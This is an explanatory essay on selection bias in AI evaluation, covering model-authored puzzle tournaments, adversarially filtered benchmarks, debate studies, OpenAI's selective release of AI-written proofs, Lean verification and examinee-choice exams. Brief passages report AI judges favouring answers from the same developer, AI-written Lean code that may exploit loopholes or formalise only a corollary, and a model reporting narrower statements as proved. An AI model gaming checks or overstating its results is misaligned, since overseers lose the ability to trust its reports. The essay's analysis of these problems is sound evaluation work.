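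This rule prevents impossible puzzles and wrong answer keys. The program checks the answers, so no model grades another. The tournament had 918 duels of 14 rounds each. Authors submitted a wrong answer in 28% of rounds, solvers succeeded in 56%, and authors scored in 16%.

An author can satisfy the rule without solving its puzzle from scratch, because it can start with the answer and work backwards. In one case, GPT-5.4 in effect asked its opponent to find a factor of a large number, and the intended factor was the known prime 2^127 − 1. Multiplying two numbers is easy, but factoring a large product can be very hard. The models solved 90% of their own valid puzzles when Henniger and Poesia later gave them the puzzles without their notes. GPT-5.4, the most successful author, solved 83% of its own, and neither it nor its opponent found an answer to 15% of them. A model can therefore win points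 for knowing an answer its opponent doesn't, as well as for reasoning ability.

Memorised facts are a riskier choice, because an opponent may have memorised them too. GPT-5.5 once built a puzzle around a number from the first Bitcoin block, and Claude Opus 4.7 recalled the number. Models from the same company might be especially likely to have memorised the same facts, but in the tournament, solvers were about as likely to solve puzzles by models from their own company as puzzles by others. This comparison would not detect facts that nearly all the models have memorised.

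Authors could also choose their own topics, and many specialised. About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved cryptography, and 81% of Gemini 3 Flash's involved manipulating individual bits. An author could therefore score well by being good at one kind of puzzle. The difficulty wasn't limited to particular opponents, though. When three models attempted all the valid puzzles outside the duels, the authors whose puzzles they found hardest were almost exactly those who had stumped the most opponents. *MathDuels* limits specialisation by assigning the areas, but its formula gives each problem a single difficulty for all solvers, so it cannot represent a problem that is easy for one group of models and hard for another.

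*League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) had models grade one another. In each round, one of eight models wrote a question, the other seven answered it, and no model graded its own answer. Models could still favour answers from the same developer's models. In programming, OpenAI's models gave each other's answers an average of 79.9 points out of 100, compared with 70.9 for other answers. Some of this gap may reflect better answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's models showed no significant difference.

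### Writing hard questions and solving them

All of these tournaments found that the best solvers are not always the best authors. *MathDuels* has some of the clearest examples.

| Model | Rank as solver | Rank as author | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 13 | 9 |
| Grok 4.20, high effort | 7 | 19 | 12 |
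| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 19 | 8 | 19 |

Models that rank higher as solvers also tend to rank higher as authors, with a correlation of about 0.59 across all 19 models. Each author rating is based on about 30 problems, so chance may explain some of the differences between the two rankings. In The Token Games, where each model wrote 714 puzzles, the correlation was 0.81.

*Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper split among nine newer models. Each model wrote ten interactive text games, with a hint for each. The games were meant to be ones that capable players would lose without the hint and win with it. The two best players, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked no higher than fourth for the difficulty of their games and seventh for the usefulness of their hints. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the third-best player, wrote the hardest games. These rankings are also fairly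 uncertain, since each model wrote only ten games. Unlike *MathDuels*, this benchmark counts each model's results on its own games toward its score as a player, which leaves some room for self-bias.

A developer who asks the strongest solver to write a benchmark may get questions that are too easy to separate the leading models. Even in *MathDuels*, which rewards difficulty, about 39% of the problems were solved by every model that attempted them. Adding more models as authors helps less if they write similar questions. In *Environment Duels*, eight of the nine models independently wrote games based on parity (whether a number is odd or even).

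An overall ranking also depends on how much weight it gives to writing questions. GPT-5.4 would lead *MathDuels* if only solving counted, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leads because writing counts for half. In *The Token Games*, solving a puzzle only earns a draw, so the overall ranking is almost the same as the ranking of models by the puzzles they write. GPT-5.5 at low effort solved 89% of the valid puzzles it received, the fifth-best result, but finished 14th of 18 because 66% of its own puzzles came with a wrong answer. For someone who needs a model to solve problems, the solver results are more useful than the overall ranking.

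The rankings do contain useful information about general ability. Overall ratings in The Token Games correlated at 0.69 to 0.84 with results on five established benchmarks. But a high author rating shows only that other models found the questions hard, not that the questions are useful for other purposes. Jin and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3.8-27B on 200 games from each of four authors and tested them on five other benchmarks. DeepSeek's games raised the average score by only 0.1 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol's raised it by 2.0.

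## Benchmarks that keep the questions a model got wrong

The tournaments rewarded models for writing questions that their rivals could not answer. Many human-written benchmarks are built using a similar rule. In adversarial collection, people or programs propose questions, the developers try them on a chosen model, and only the questions it gets wrong go into the test. This quickly produces a hard test, which developers want because leading models soon score near the maximum on ordinary ones. But the chosen model's mistakes determine which questions are in the test, so its score is too low and comparisons with other models are unfair to it.

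### Two filtered tests

TruthfulQA measures whether models repeat popular misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. To build it, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tried them on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They sampled several answers to each question and dropped the questions that the model consistently got right, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380, which they did not test on the model. The best model they evaluated answered 58% of the 817 questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. The paper's appendix reports better results from newer models.

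*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) filtered questions more strictly. Contributors, mostly academics, tried each question on four leading models, including GPT-4o and o1, and on two more if it had no image. Short-answer questions passed only if every model got them wrong, while multiple-choice questions could pass if one model got them right, since it might have guessed. The team logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to expert review. The public test has 2,500 questions.

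When the exam was released, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reports that the top score had reached about 38% by early 2026, before today's leading models came out. The testing company Artificial Analysis now lists the full exam as a legacy test in *Intelligence Benchmarking* and uses a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond instead.

### What filtering does to a score

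Suppose models A and B each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors are independent. A developer runs A once on 1,000 questions and keeps the 300 it gets wrong. A's recorded score on those questions is 0%, while B will get about 70% of them right. Even a weaker model with 60% accuracy would appear far better than A if its errors were also independent of A's.

If the developer reruns A with fresh randomness, A will also score about 70%, because all its errors were due to chance. If A had failed those 300 questions because it lacked the knowledge to answer them, it would score 0% again. Most real cases probably fall in between.

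| A's chance of a correct answer | First run, all 1,000 questions | First run, kept questions | Second run, kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| 100% on 600 questions, 50% on 200, 0% on 200 | 70% | 0% | 17% |
| 100% on 700 questions, 0% on 300 | 70% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, the 300 kept questions consist of 200 that A never gets right and 100 that it got wrong by bad luck. On the second run, A gets about 50 of those 100 right.

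This recovery is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones when chance played a part. The covariance formula gives its size. Let e be A's chance of error on a question. A question's chance of being kept is also e, so its selection weight is e/mean(e), and

A's error on a second run = mean(e) + Var(e)/mean(e).

If e is the same for every question, the variance is zero and A recovers completely. The more its errors concentrate on particular questions, the less it recovers. In the middle row, the mean is 0.3 and the variance is 0.16, which gives an error of 83%. A second run removes the effect of bad luck, but it does not restore A's average of 70%, because the kept questions are harder for A.

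Chance still plays a part in the errors of current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 easy prompts in families of four similar ones. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and similar prompts, yet they succeeded at least once in every family. A filter based on a single attempt would therefore keep some questions that these models can usually answer. But the errors were not purely random, since 73% of the wrong answers across the study involved visual perception.

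Requiring several models to fail reduces the role of luck. If six models each have an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly, all six will fail it only 1.6% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, all six will fail 53% of the time. The questions that remain are therefore mostly ones that every model is likely to get wrong. Phan and colleagues attribute the scores above zero on their exam to randomness in the models' answers, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. They also acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design".

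Readers can see the bias in real data from TruthfulQA, because Lin and colleagues reported scores on the unfiltered questions separately. The table shows the average truth score, where 1 means every answer was true. The scores on the filtered questions are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Unfiltered questions | Filtered questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, second-largest version | 0.258 | 0.217 | 0.236 |
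| GPT-3, largest version (used for filtering) | 0.284 | 0.144 | 0.209 |
| GPT-3, largest version, told to be truthful | 0.595 | 0.578 | 0.586 |

The largest version of GPT-3 beat the second-largest on the unfiltered questions but lost to it overall. The paper's main finding, that larger models tended to be less truthful, does not depend on this reversal. The two smallest versions scored higher than both on the unfiltered questions, and a separate family of models that was not used to filter the questions showed a similar trend.

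Filtering lowered the same model's score much less when its prompt encouraged truthful answers. That prompt changed the model's answers, often making them noncommittal, which counts as truthful. Filtering therefore penalises a model most when it is tested with the same settings used for filtering.

### Debate studies that start from the judge's mistakes

A debate study could go wrong in the same way. Researchers might keep only the questions that the unaided judge got wrong, reasoning that debate is needed only where the judge fails alone, and a useless debate would then appear to help.

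Suppose a judge faces 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. It can answer 400 and guesses the other 600, so it gets about 700 right. The researchers keep the 300 it got wrong, all of which were guesses, and show the judge a debate on each. If the debates contain no useful information, the judge guesses again and gets about half right, so its accuracy on these questions seems to have risen from 0% to 50%.

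To expose the error, the researchers have the judge answer the kept questions again without a debate, and use this second run instead of the first as the baseline for the debate results.

| Effect of the debates | Accuracy with debate | Apparent gain over the first run | Gain over a fresh baseline of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40% | +40 points | −10 points |
| None | 50% | +50 points | 0 |
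| Helpful | 60% | +60 points | +10 points |

Without the fresh baseline, even a debate that misleads the judge looks like a great success. With 300 questions, the difference between two runs has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the researchers would also need more questions or repeated runs to detect a small effect.

The second run must be as open to chance as the debate condition. An AI judge set to give its most likely answer every time may repeat its 300 mistakes. A debate transcript changes the input, however, and could change some close decisions even if it is useless. A better control would give the judge an irrelevant text of similar length. Human judges may remember their earlier answers, so researchers could randomly assign new people to answer with or without a debate.

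Measuring the judge's baseline again makes the comparison fair, but only for the kept questions. The set excludes the 400 questions that the judge always gets right, so the study would miss any harm that debate does on those questions. Carro and colleagues found that debate made one small AI judge less accurate. They could not have observed this if they had used only questions that the judge first got wrong and taken its recorded score of 0% as the baseline.

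Filtering by the mistakes of someone other than the test subject is less risky. Michael and colleagues kept questions that most readers had got wrong under time pressure, and used different people as judges. The judges in debate and consultancy answered questions from the same filtered set, so luck in the filtering did not favour either method.

### The dispute over comparing models

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that current models getting a question wrong is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the question to be useful. They point out that a new model can rank first by making different mistakes from the model used for filtering, even if it makes just as many. A developer could exploit this by avoiding that model's training data, so that the two models share fewer mistakes. Filtering can also remove whole skills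 from a test if the filtering model has mastered them, and a later model that lacks those skills would lose no points.

They agree that tests need to be harder or much larger. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand questions, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They estimate that 500,000 carefully labelled examples would cost over $1 million even for a simple task. Filtering is cheaper because it removes the questions on which good models no longer differ.

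In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how adversarial filtering affects model rankings. (Samuel Bowman is an author of both papers, so they are not independent critiques.) They applied an automatic filter, AFLite, to four language datasets, using 18 models in turn as the adversary, the model whose successes determine which examples to remove. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the examples, removes the examples that enough of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest.

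Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly all the models. On one dataset, where models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, most scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The rankings also depended on the adversary. A model tested on examples filtered with that same model usually fell several places and never rose. Random variation explains some of the instability, because small differences can reorder models whose scores are all close to chance.

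Questions written by people showed a similar pattern. In the later rounds of the ANLI dataset, annotators tried to fool the model RoBERTa-Large. That model later scored well below chance, while most other models scored about at chance. Difficulty alone would not explain a score below chance. The evidence is limited because the comparison covered only two human-written datasets and two of the models used to build them.

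Filtering also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and a model answers those 20 and 90% of the other 980 correctly. The filter keeps the 98 questions the model got wrong and the 20 on which its correct answer was marked wrong, so the share with a wrong key rises from 2% to 17%. Phang and colleagues found that stronger adversaries selected more of the examples on which human annotators disagreed, although some of those may be ambiguous rather than mislabeled.

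Humanity's Last Exam faced the same risk, because its reviewers did not have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. The team later removed faulty questions, and estimates that experts still disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. In biology, chemistry and health, the figure is about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer counts as disagreement. Some of this disagreement comes from the difficulty of the subjects rather than from filtering. Either way, high scores are hard to interpret, because a model could lose points for a correct answer.

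The best-known defence of such benchmarks comes from Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), who built Dynabench, a platform where people write examples that fool a model but not another person. In *Dynabench*, they argue that the worst case matters much more than the average for systems in critical roles, and that ordinary tests overstate what models can do. At the time, the best models scored over 90% on two standard datasets of sentence pairs but no more than 50% on the later rounds of ANLI. In many cases the annotators had been trying to fool a different model, so they had found weaknesses that the models shared.

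A random sample can easily miss rare weaknesses. If a model fails on one input in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 inputs has only about a 10% chance of including a failure. Someone who suspects what triggers the failure can test that trigger directly.

Dynabench's developers began using two models with different designs as targets to avoid tying the test too closely to one model. Phang and colleagues expect a varied group of adversaries to make rankings fairer, but not to solve the problem of disputed labels. Developers can check for bias by comparing models from the families used in filtering with models from other families, as in *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese. A gap between the two groups could also reflect a real difference in ability, so their scores on unfiltered questions are useful too.

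### Worst-case searches and average accuracy

The two sides disagree less about using adversarial questions to search for failures. A single confirmed failure disproves the claim that a system never fails, no matter how it was found. Bowman and Dahl accept adversarial competitions as a supplement to ordinary tests. In these competitions, people compare how hard it is to find valid failures in several systems. Kiela and colleagues propose a similar measure, how often people succeed in fooling a model. In the later rounds of ANLI, crowd workers succeeded in fewer than one in ten attempts.

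This rate counts the attempts that failed to fool the model, which a score on the kept questions leaves out. A set of 50 questions the model got wrong could come from 100 attempts or 100,000, and the model would score 0% either way. But the rate doesn't estimate average accuracy, because it depends on how skilled and persistent the people trying to fool the model are. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to fool models much more often than crowd workers did.

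Reweighting the kept questions also cannot recover average accuracy. A question that the model always answers correctly never passes the filter, so the kept set contains no information about how common such questions are. If the developer drew the original questions at random and recorded every result, the average can be calculated from those records. In the example with models A and B, A got 700 of 1,000 right before the developer discarded anything. The contributors to Humanity's Last Exam tried to write questions that models would fail, so even a complete record of their attempts would not give a model's average accuracy on academic questions.

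Lin and colleagues say that their questions test for a weakness rather than performance on a useful task, and that the scores may overstate or understate how truthful a deployed system is.

A filtered set also stops being a worst-case test when a new model arrives. It contains questions that older models failed, and a new model may answer those correctly while having weaknesses of its own that nobody has looked for. Kiela and colleagues report that training on adversarial examples removed some weaknesses, but people could still find others. A high score on Humanity's Last Exam in late 2026 therefore shows that a model can answer many questions that leading models got wrong in 2024. Finding that model's own worst failures would require a new search.

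## AI proofs in mathematics, where the developer picks which results to publish

A developer that publishes AI proofs usually shows the problems its model solved, whereas adversarial filtering keeps the questions a model got wrong. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), citing the company's repository, reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

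The arguing party here is the model together with the company that decides what to publish. The judge is the mathematician or computer program that checks the proof.

### What the October figures measure

OpenAI published full or partial results on 372 of the 4,000 problems it attempted, or about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts full solutions at 63% of the 372 and special cases at another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

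The 9% is not the model's accuracy, because it doesn't show what the model wrote on the other 3,600 or so problems. The model may have admitted defeat, or it may have written wrong proofs that OpenAI then discarded. Two hypothetical models could lead to the same release:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Proofs written | 4,000 | 400 |
| Correct proofs, all published | 372 | 372 |
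| Share of problems solved | 9% | 9% |
| Share of written proofs that are wrong | 91% | 7% |

A mathematician who later used these models without the company's filter would notice the difference at once. Model A would produce a wrong proof nine times out of ten, whereas Model B would usually report that it had no proof.

After one day, the three withdrawals amounted to 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but nobody can check that many research papers in a day. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics. Even a final count of errors in the published papers would leave out any wrong proofs that OpenAI caught before publication.

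The withdrawal rate also depends on which papers are counted. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with some code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and the three withdrawn papers had none. Among the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, the rate is 0.8%.

The errors are also not independent. A single sign error invalidated all three manuscripts because two of them used a construction from the first. Another paper in the release shows that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so a mistake in either would undermine it.

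Leaving out failures also understates the computing needed for each result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If failed attempts took as long, the 4,000 attempts used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each problem with a published result.

### What developers report about failures

OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems around the start of August, at a stated cost of less than $2,000 each. The blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500. If so, the success rate was 2%, and the cost per solution, counting failures, could have been as high as $100,000. The rumour is weak evidence, but the announcement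 included no figure to check it against.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a new model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but it had not yet released the proofs. Leech and colleagues contrast October's 9% success rate on 4,000 problems with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The company may have moved on to harder problems or spent less computing on each, so the lower rate doesn't mean the model got worse. A developer can also change the rate by changing the list of problems. If half of the 4,000 were hopeless, leaving them out would double the rate to nearly 19%.

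AGMAI, the advisory group mentioned in OpenAI's September post, consists of nine mathematicians who are unpaid and independent of AI companies. A week before the October release, it published recommendations based partly on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that a lab releasing many results at once disclose how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models failed to solve. The qualifier about difficulty matters because a total that mixes famous conjectures with minor exercises is hard to interpret.

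OpenAI said it had drawn on these recommendations, and it did publish the number of attempted problems. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) still complained that "we know nothing about the failure rate". This is overstated, since the 4,000 figure gives a rough failure rate per problem. But the figure doesn't show how often the model wrote a wrong proof, which is how Model A and Model B differ.

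Readers who want to know how the model works also depend on OpenAI's selection. AGMAI asked labs to publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result, but Leech and colleagues found them for only ten of the proofs, and OpenAI chose those ten.

### Accuracy and coverage

Machine learning researchers use the term selective prediction for systems that may decline to answer. Such a system needs two figures: its accuracy on the questions it answers, and its coverage, the share of all questions that it answers. Usually the system assigns each answer a confidence score and gives the answer only if the score is above some threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores are any good, raises accuracy. Here is an invented system facing 1,000 questions:

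| Answers only if confidence is at least | Questions answered | Right answers | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 98 | 10% | 98% |
| 70% | 300 | 270 | 30% | 90% |
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 50% | 80% |
| 0% | 1,000 | 500 | 100% | 50% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the accuracy–coverage curve. All four rows describe the same system, so a developer could truthfully report 98% or 50% accuracy. In the covariance formula, the 90% threshold gives the 100 most confident answers a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 0.

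The shape of the curve shows how well the system's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If the scores were meaningless, the system would be right about half the time at every threshold, and the curve would be flat. A fair comparison of two systems must use the same coverage for both or compare their whole curves. Otherwise a system can look better just by refusing most questions, as the model trained with KnowRL did.

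The October release gives one point on such a curve. Its coverage is about 9%, and its accuracy will become clearer as people check the papers. That point reflects both the model and the company's checks. A curve for the model alone requires the confidence scores it gave before anyone checked its proofs, and the results for the proofs that failed. If a company publishes only the proofs it has found to be correct, readers benefit from the checking, but the published accuracy doesn't show how far to trust the model's next proof.

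### What a machine-checked proof changes

Suppose a referee accepts every correct proof and 5% of wrong ones. Model A wrote 3,628 wrong proofs, so the referee accepts about 181 of them alongside the 372 correct ones, and about a third of the accepted proofs are wrong. Model B wrote only 28 wrong proofs, so the same referee accepts one or two of them, and less than half a percent of Model B's accepted proofs are wrong. When a referee is fallible, readers need to know how many wrong proofs the model wrote to decide how far to trust an acceptance.

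A judge who never accepts a wrong proof doesn't need to know how the developer chose which results to publish. Lean comes close to this standard. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. A theorem that passed the check would be just as true whether OpenAI had attempted 4,000 problems or four million, even if it published only its favourite result. The selection affects only statements about how often the model succeeds. Designers of cryptographic proof systems aim for something similar when they require soundness for every statement.

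Lean checks only the formal statement it receives, which may not be the theorem in the paper. Xena, a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, advises running tests before trusting AI-written code, partly because AI systems may exploit loopholes. Lean itself had a soundness bug in 2026. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically run these tests on the October release.

In a passage that theHigherGeometer quotes, Xena reports that 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena's impression is that the company published before some of the formal versions were complete.

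This reintroduces selection within a single paper. If a model formalises whatever it can, the checked parts will tend to be the easier ones, and the remaining errors will be in the unchecked parts. A reader who assumes that the accompanying Lean code proves the main theorem would be wrong for about 13% of those theorems.

A mismatch is easier to spot in some theorems than in others. In one result from the release, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is only nine lines and uses the standard definition from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which leaves little room for rigging. A theorem that needs pages of new definitions gives its author many more places to change the meaning.

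*KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) tested a way to prevent such mismatches. Its AI agents translate the proofs in a statistics paper into Lean, with separate agents writing and reviewing the translation. They compare each formal statement with the paper before anyone tries to prove it, and the software then records a fingerprint of the statement so that later changes can be detected. Each result is classified as verified, verified on stated assumptions, flawed or unfinished. The "unfinished" category matters for selection because it keeps failures in the report.

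Wang ran KAPPA on three published papers as they stood before their public corrections, and it found the known error in each. Without KAPPA's procedure, the same language model working with Lean reported some statements as proved when it had proved only narrower ones. The procedure seems to help, though three papers are too few to estimate how often it would miss an error.

### Problem lists that the developer does not control

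Checking the statements makes each result more reliable but does not give a success rate. To measure one, someone other than the developer can choose a fixed list of problems and count how many the model solves. Leech and colleagues report that the October results include apparent proofs for 90 (18%) of the "top 500" open problems, as ranked by AI models. OpenAI cannot raise this percentage by not reporting failures, because a problem counts as unsolved whether the model failed on it or never tried it.

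For the same reason, the 18% may not be the success rate per attempt. If OpenAI gave its model only 200 of the 500 problems, the model solved 45% of them. If the model tried all 500, its success rate was 18%, about twice its rate on the rest of the 4,000. A fixed list also doesn't stop a developer from using far more computing on problems that it knows people will count. The list has to exist before the results do, or its makers could favour problems that a model has already solved.

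Lean's public benchmark, lean-eval, also does not let solvers decide the formal statement. Reviewers approve each problem, already written in Lean, and a program called comparator checks entrants' solutions. An entrant who proves an easier corollary instead gets no credit. AGMAI asks labs to include a file for comparator with their own releases. Anyone, including entrants, may propose new problems for lean-eval, so its independence depends on the reviewers.

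Axiom Math's Axiom Prover leads the Lean leaderboard with 264 solved problems. Most of the benchmark's problems are not open, and its organisers prefer ones that already have a public proof in ordinary mathematical language. A high score therefore shows that a system can write difficult proofs in Lean, but not how often it would solve a problem no one has solved before.

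## Exams in which students choose their questions, and adaptive tests

Outsiders cannot see how OpenAI's model did on the problems that produced no paper. Education researchers have collected the equivalent data for students by letting them choose between exam questions and then making them answer the rejected ones too. The student both chooses the questions and is the person whose ability the exam measures.

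*Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items* (Patterson, 2013) traces choice in exams back to an Oxford examination of 1858. In an earlier version of the Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry exam, American high school students had to answer three of five long problems. Supporters mainly argue that choice is fair because teachers cover different topics. A student who can analyse historical sources shouldn't lose marks because a question is about a war the class never studied.

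Students who choose three problems out of five can do so in ten ways, so they are in effect taking ten different exams. Wainer, Wang and Thissen (1991) point out in *How Well Can We Equate Test Forms That Are Constructed by Examinees?* that good practice requires adjusting scores when versions of an exam differ in difficulty. The usual methods of adjustment don't strictly apply when the students put the versions together.

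### Comparing people who answered different questions

Item response theory is a family of statistical models for comparing people who answered different questions. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which *MathDuels* used to rate AI models. For a person of ability θ and a question, or item, of difficulty b, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A student's chance of answering an item correctly depends only on the difference between the student's ability and the item's difficulty. A student who gets 60% of items of difficulty 1 right therefore has an estimated ability of about 1.4, while one who gets 80% of items of difficulty −1 right has an estimated ability of only 0.4.

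Test makers first have to estimate how difficult the items are, usually by trying them out on a similar group of people. This step, called calibration, is expensive. *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice* (Pena, Costa and Oliveira, 2018) reports that Brazil's government spent about $3.5 million on it for one national exam in 2010. The standard method then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain the recorded answers. It skips the items a person didn't answer, which is harmless only if the reason they were left unanswered gives no further information about the person or the missing answers.

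### Making students answer the questions they rejected

Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, tested this with the "choose one, answer all" design. Students answered 20 multiple-choice items from AP chemistry. For three pairs of items, they also said which one they would rather answer, but had to answer both. Pena and colleagues put the number of students at 225, while an abstract of the 1993 report gives 213.

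In one pair, item 12 was much harder than item 11, and only 20% of the students preferred it. Those students did far better on item 11, which they would have skipped, than on item 12. The students who preferred item 11 did better than them on both items. In a real exam, the students who chose item 12 would have scored lower partly because they knew less chemistry and partly because they chose badly, and the examiners could not have separated the two causes.

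The report concludes that fair tests with choice are possible only when the choice "is unnecessary". To adjust the scores, examiners need to know how students would have done on the items they skipped, and ordinary exams don't provide that information. If the items are equally hard for everyone, no adjustment is needed, but then students gain nothing by choosing. Patterson describes a related problem with exams that measure a single ability. If students score higher on some items than on others, those items must be easier (or marked more leniently), and a correct adjustment would take away whatever students gained by picking them.

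Choice has a better record in essay exams. Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1996), in *Choice Among Essay Topics*, studied history students who wrote on both their preferred topic and another one. Scores were about a third of a standard deviation higher on the preferred topic. They also correlated slightly better with a separate measure of the students' knowledge of history (0.40 against 0.34 in US history, and 0.52 against 0.44 in European history), so choice did not make the essays a worse measure of what students knew. However, 32% of the US history students and 29% of the European history students scored higher on the topic they had rejected. Some of these apparent mistakes may only reflect luck in the marking, since a single essay is a noisy measure.

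Wainer and Thissen (1994) argue in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing* that choice doesn't bring out students' best performance, so examiners cannot fairly offer it unless they can adjust for differences in difficulty between questions. Making that adjustment requires answers from motivated students who did not choose their own questions. Patterson thinks choice can be acceptable when the topic is only a means of testing a general skill, such as building a historical argument, but not in medical licensing, where a candidate who can draw blood must also be able to stitch a wound.

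Students' choices are hard to predict. Wang (1999) gave a short chemistry exam and a questionnaire to 618 students in Hawaii. The students favoured problems that looked easier, but these were not always easier. Patterson describes an earlier study of schoolchildren in which the weaker pupils in two of three grades tended to choose the easier items, the opposite of the chemistry result.

The questions students choose can still contain a lot of information about their ability, and a method that ignores the choice loses that information. In *Choosing*, Thissen and Wainer (1992) found that a score based only on which questions students picked may be as reliable as ordinary marking.

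### When the choice can be ignored

Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, worked out when the standard method remains valid. Let R be the record of which items a student chose, Y_obs the answers the examiners saw, and Y_mis the answers the student would have given to the other items. With abilities θ and difficulties b, the two conditions are

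P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis, θ, b) = P(R | Y_obs, θ, b)

P(R | Y_obs, θ, b) = P(R | Y_obs).

The first condition is that, after taking the recorded answers into account, students cannot tell which items they would get right. The second is that, again given those answers, students' preference for easier or harder items does not depend on their ability. When both hold, statisticians call the selection ignorable, because leaving R out of the calculation does not bias the result. The standard method needs both conditions except in extraordinary circumstances.

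An example shows what happens when the first condition fails. A student must answer one of two items and has an independent 50% chance of getting each right. If the student can tell which answer would be right, the chance of a mark is 75%, because the student fails only when both answers would be wrong. In the Rasch model, a 75% chance means ability exceeds difficulty by 1.1 units. An examiner who ignores the choice will overestimate the student's ability by 1.1 units, or underestimate the items' difficulty by the same amount.

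The second condition can fail even if students have no idea which particular answers they will get right. Suppose an item has difficulty 2, a strong student has ability 2 and a weak student has ability 0. The strong student has a 50% chance of getting it wrong, and the weak student an 88% chance. A wrong answer alone therefore favours the weak student by odds of about 1.8 to 1. But if strong students choose this item 80% of the time and weak students 20% of the time, the chance of choosing it and then failing is 0.8 × 0.50 = 40% for the strong student and 0.2 × 0.88 = 18% for the weak one. A wrong answer on an item the student chose therefore favours the strong student by about 2.3 to 1.

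Bradlow and Thomas simulated both failures with 5,000 students and 200 items. Fifty items were compulsory, and the other 150 formed 75 pairs. Students chose one item from each pair. When students could tell which items they would get right, the Rasch model underestimated the difficulty of the compulsory items, and that of the paired items even more. The error can spread to the compulsory items because the method estimates all abilities and difficulties together.

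When students' choices depended on their ability, the method overestimated the difficulty of the hard items and underestimated that of the easy ones. In this simulation, above-average students picked the easier item of a pair 95% of the time, and below-average students picked the harder one 95% of the time. Most answers to the hard items therefore came from weak students, and the method did not fully adjust for that. Patterson finds this rule unrealistic because weak students are more likely to be unable to tell which item is harder than to prefer the harder one. The simulation shows the direction of the error under one extreme pattern, and Bradlow and Thomas themselves said that very little was known about how large such violations are in practice.

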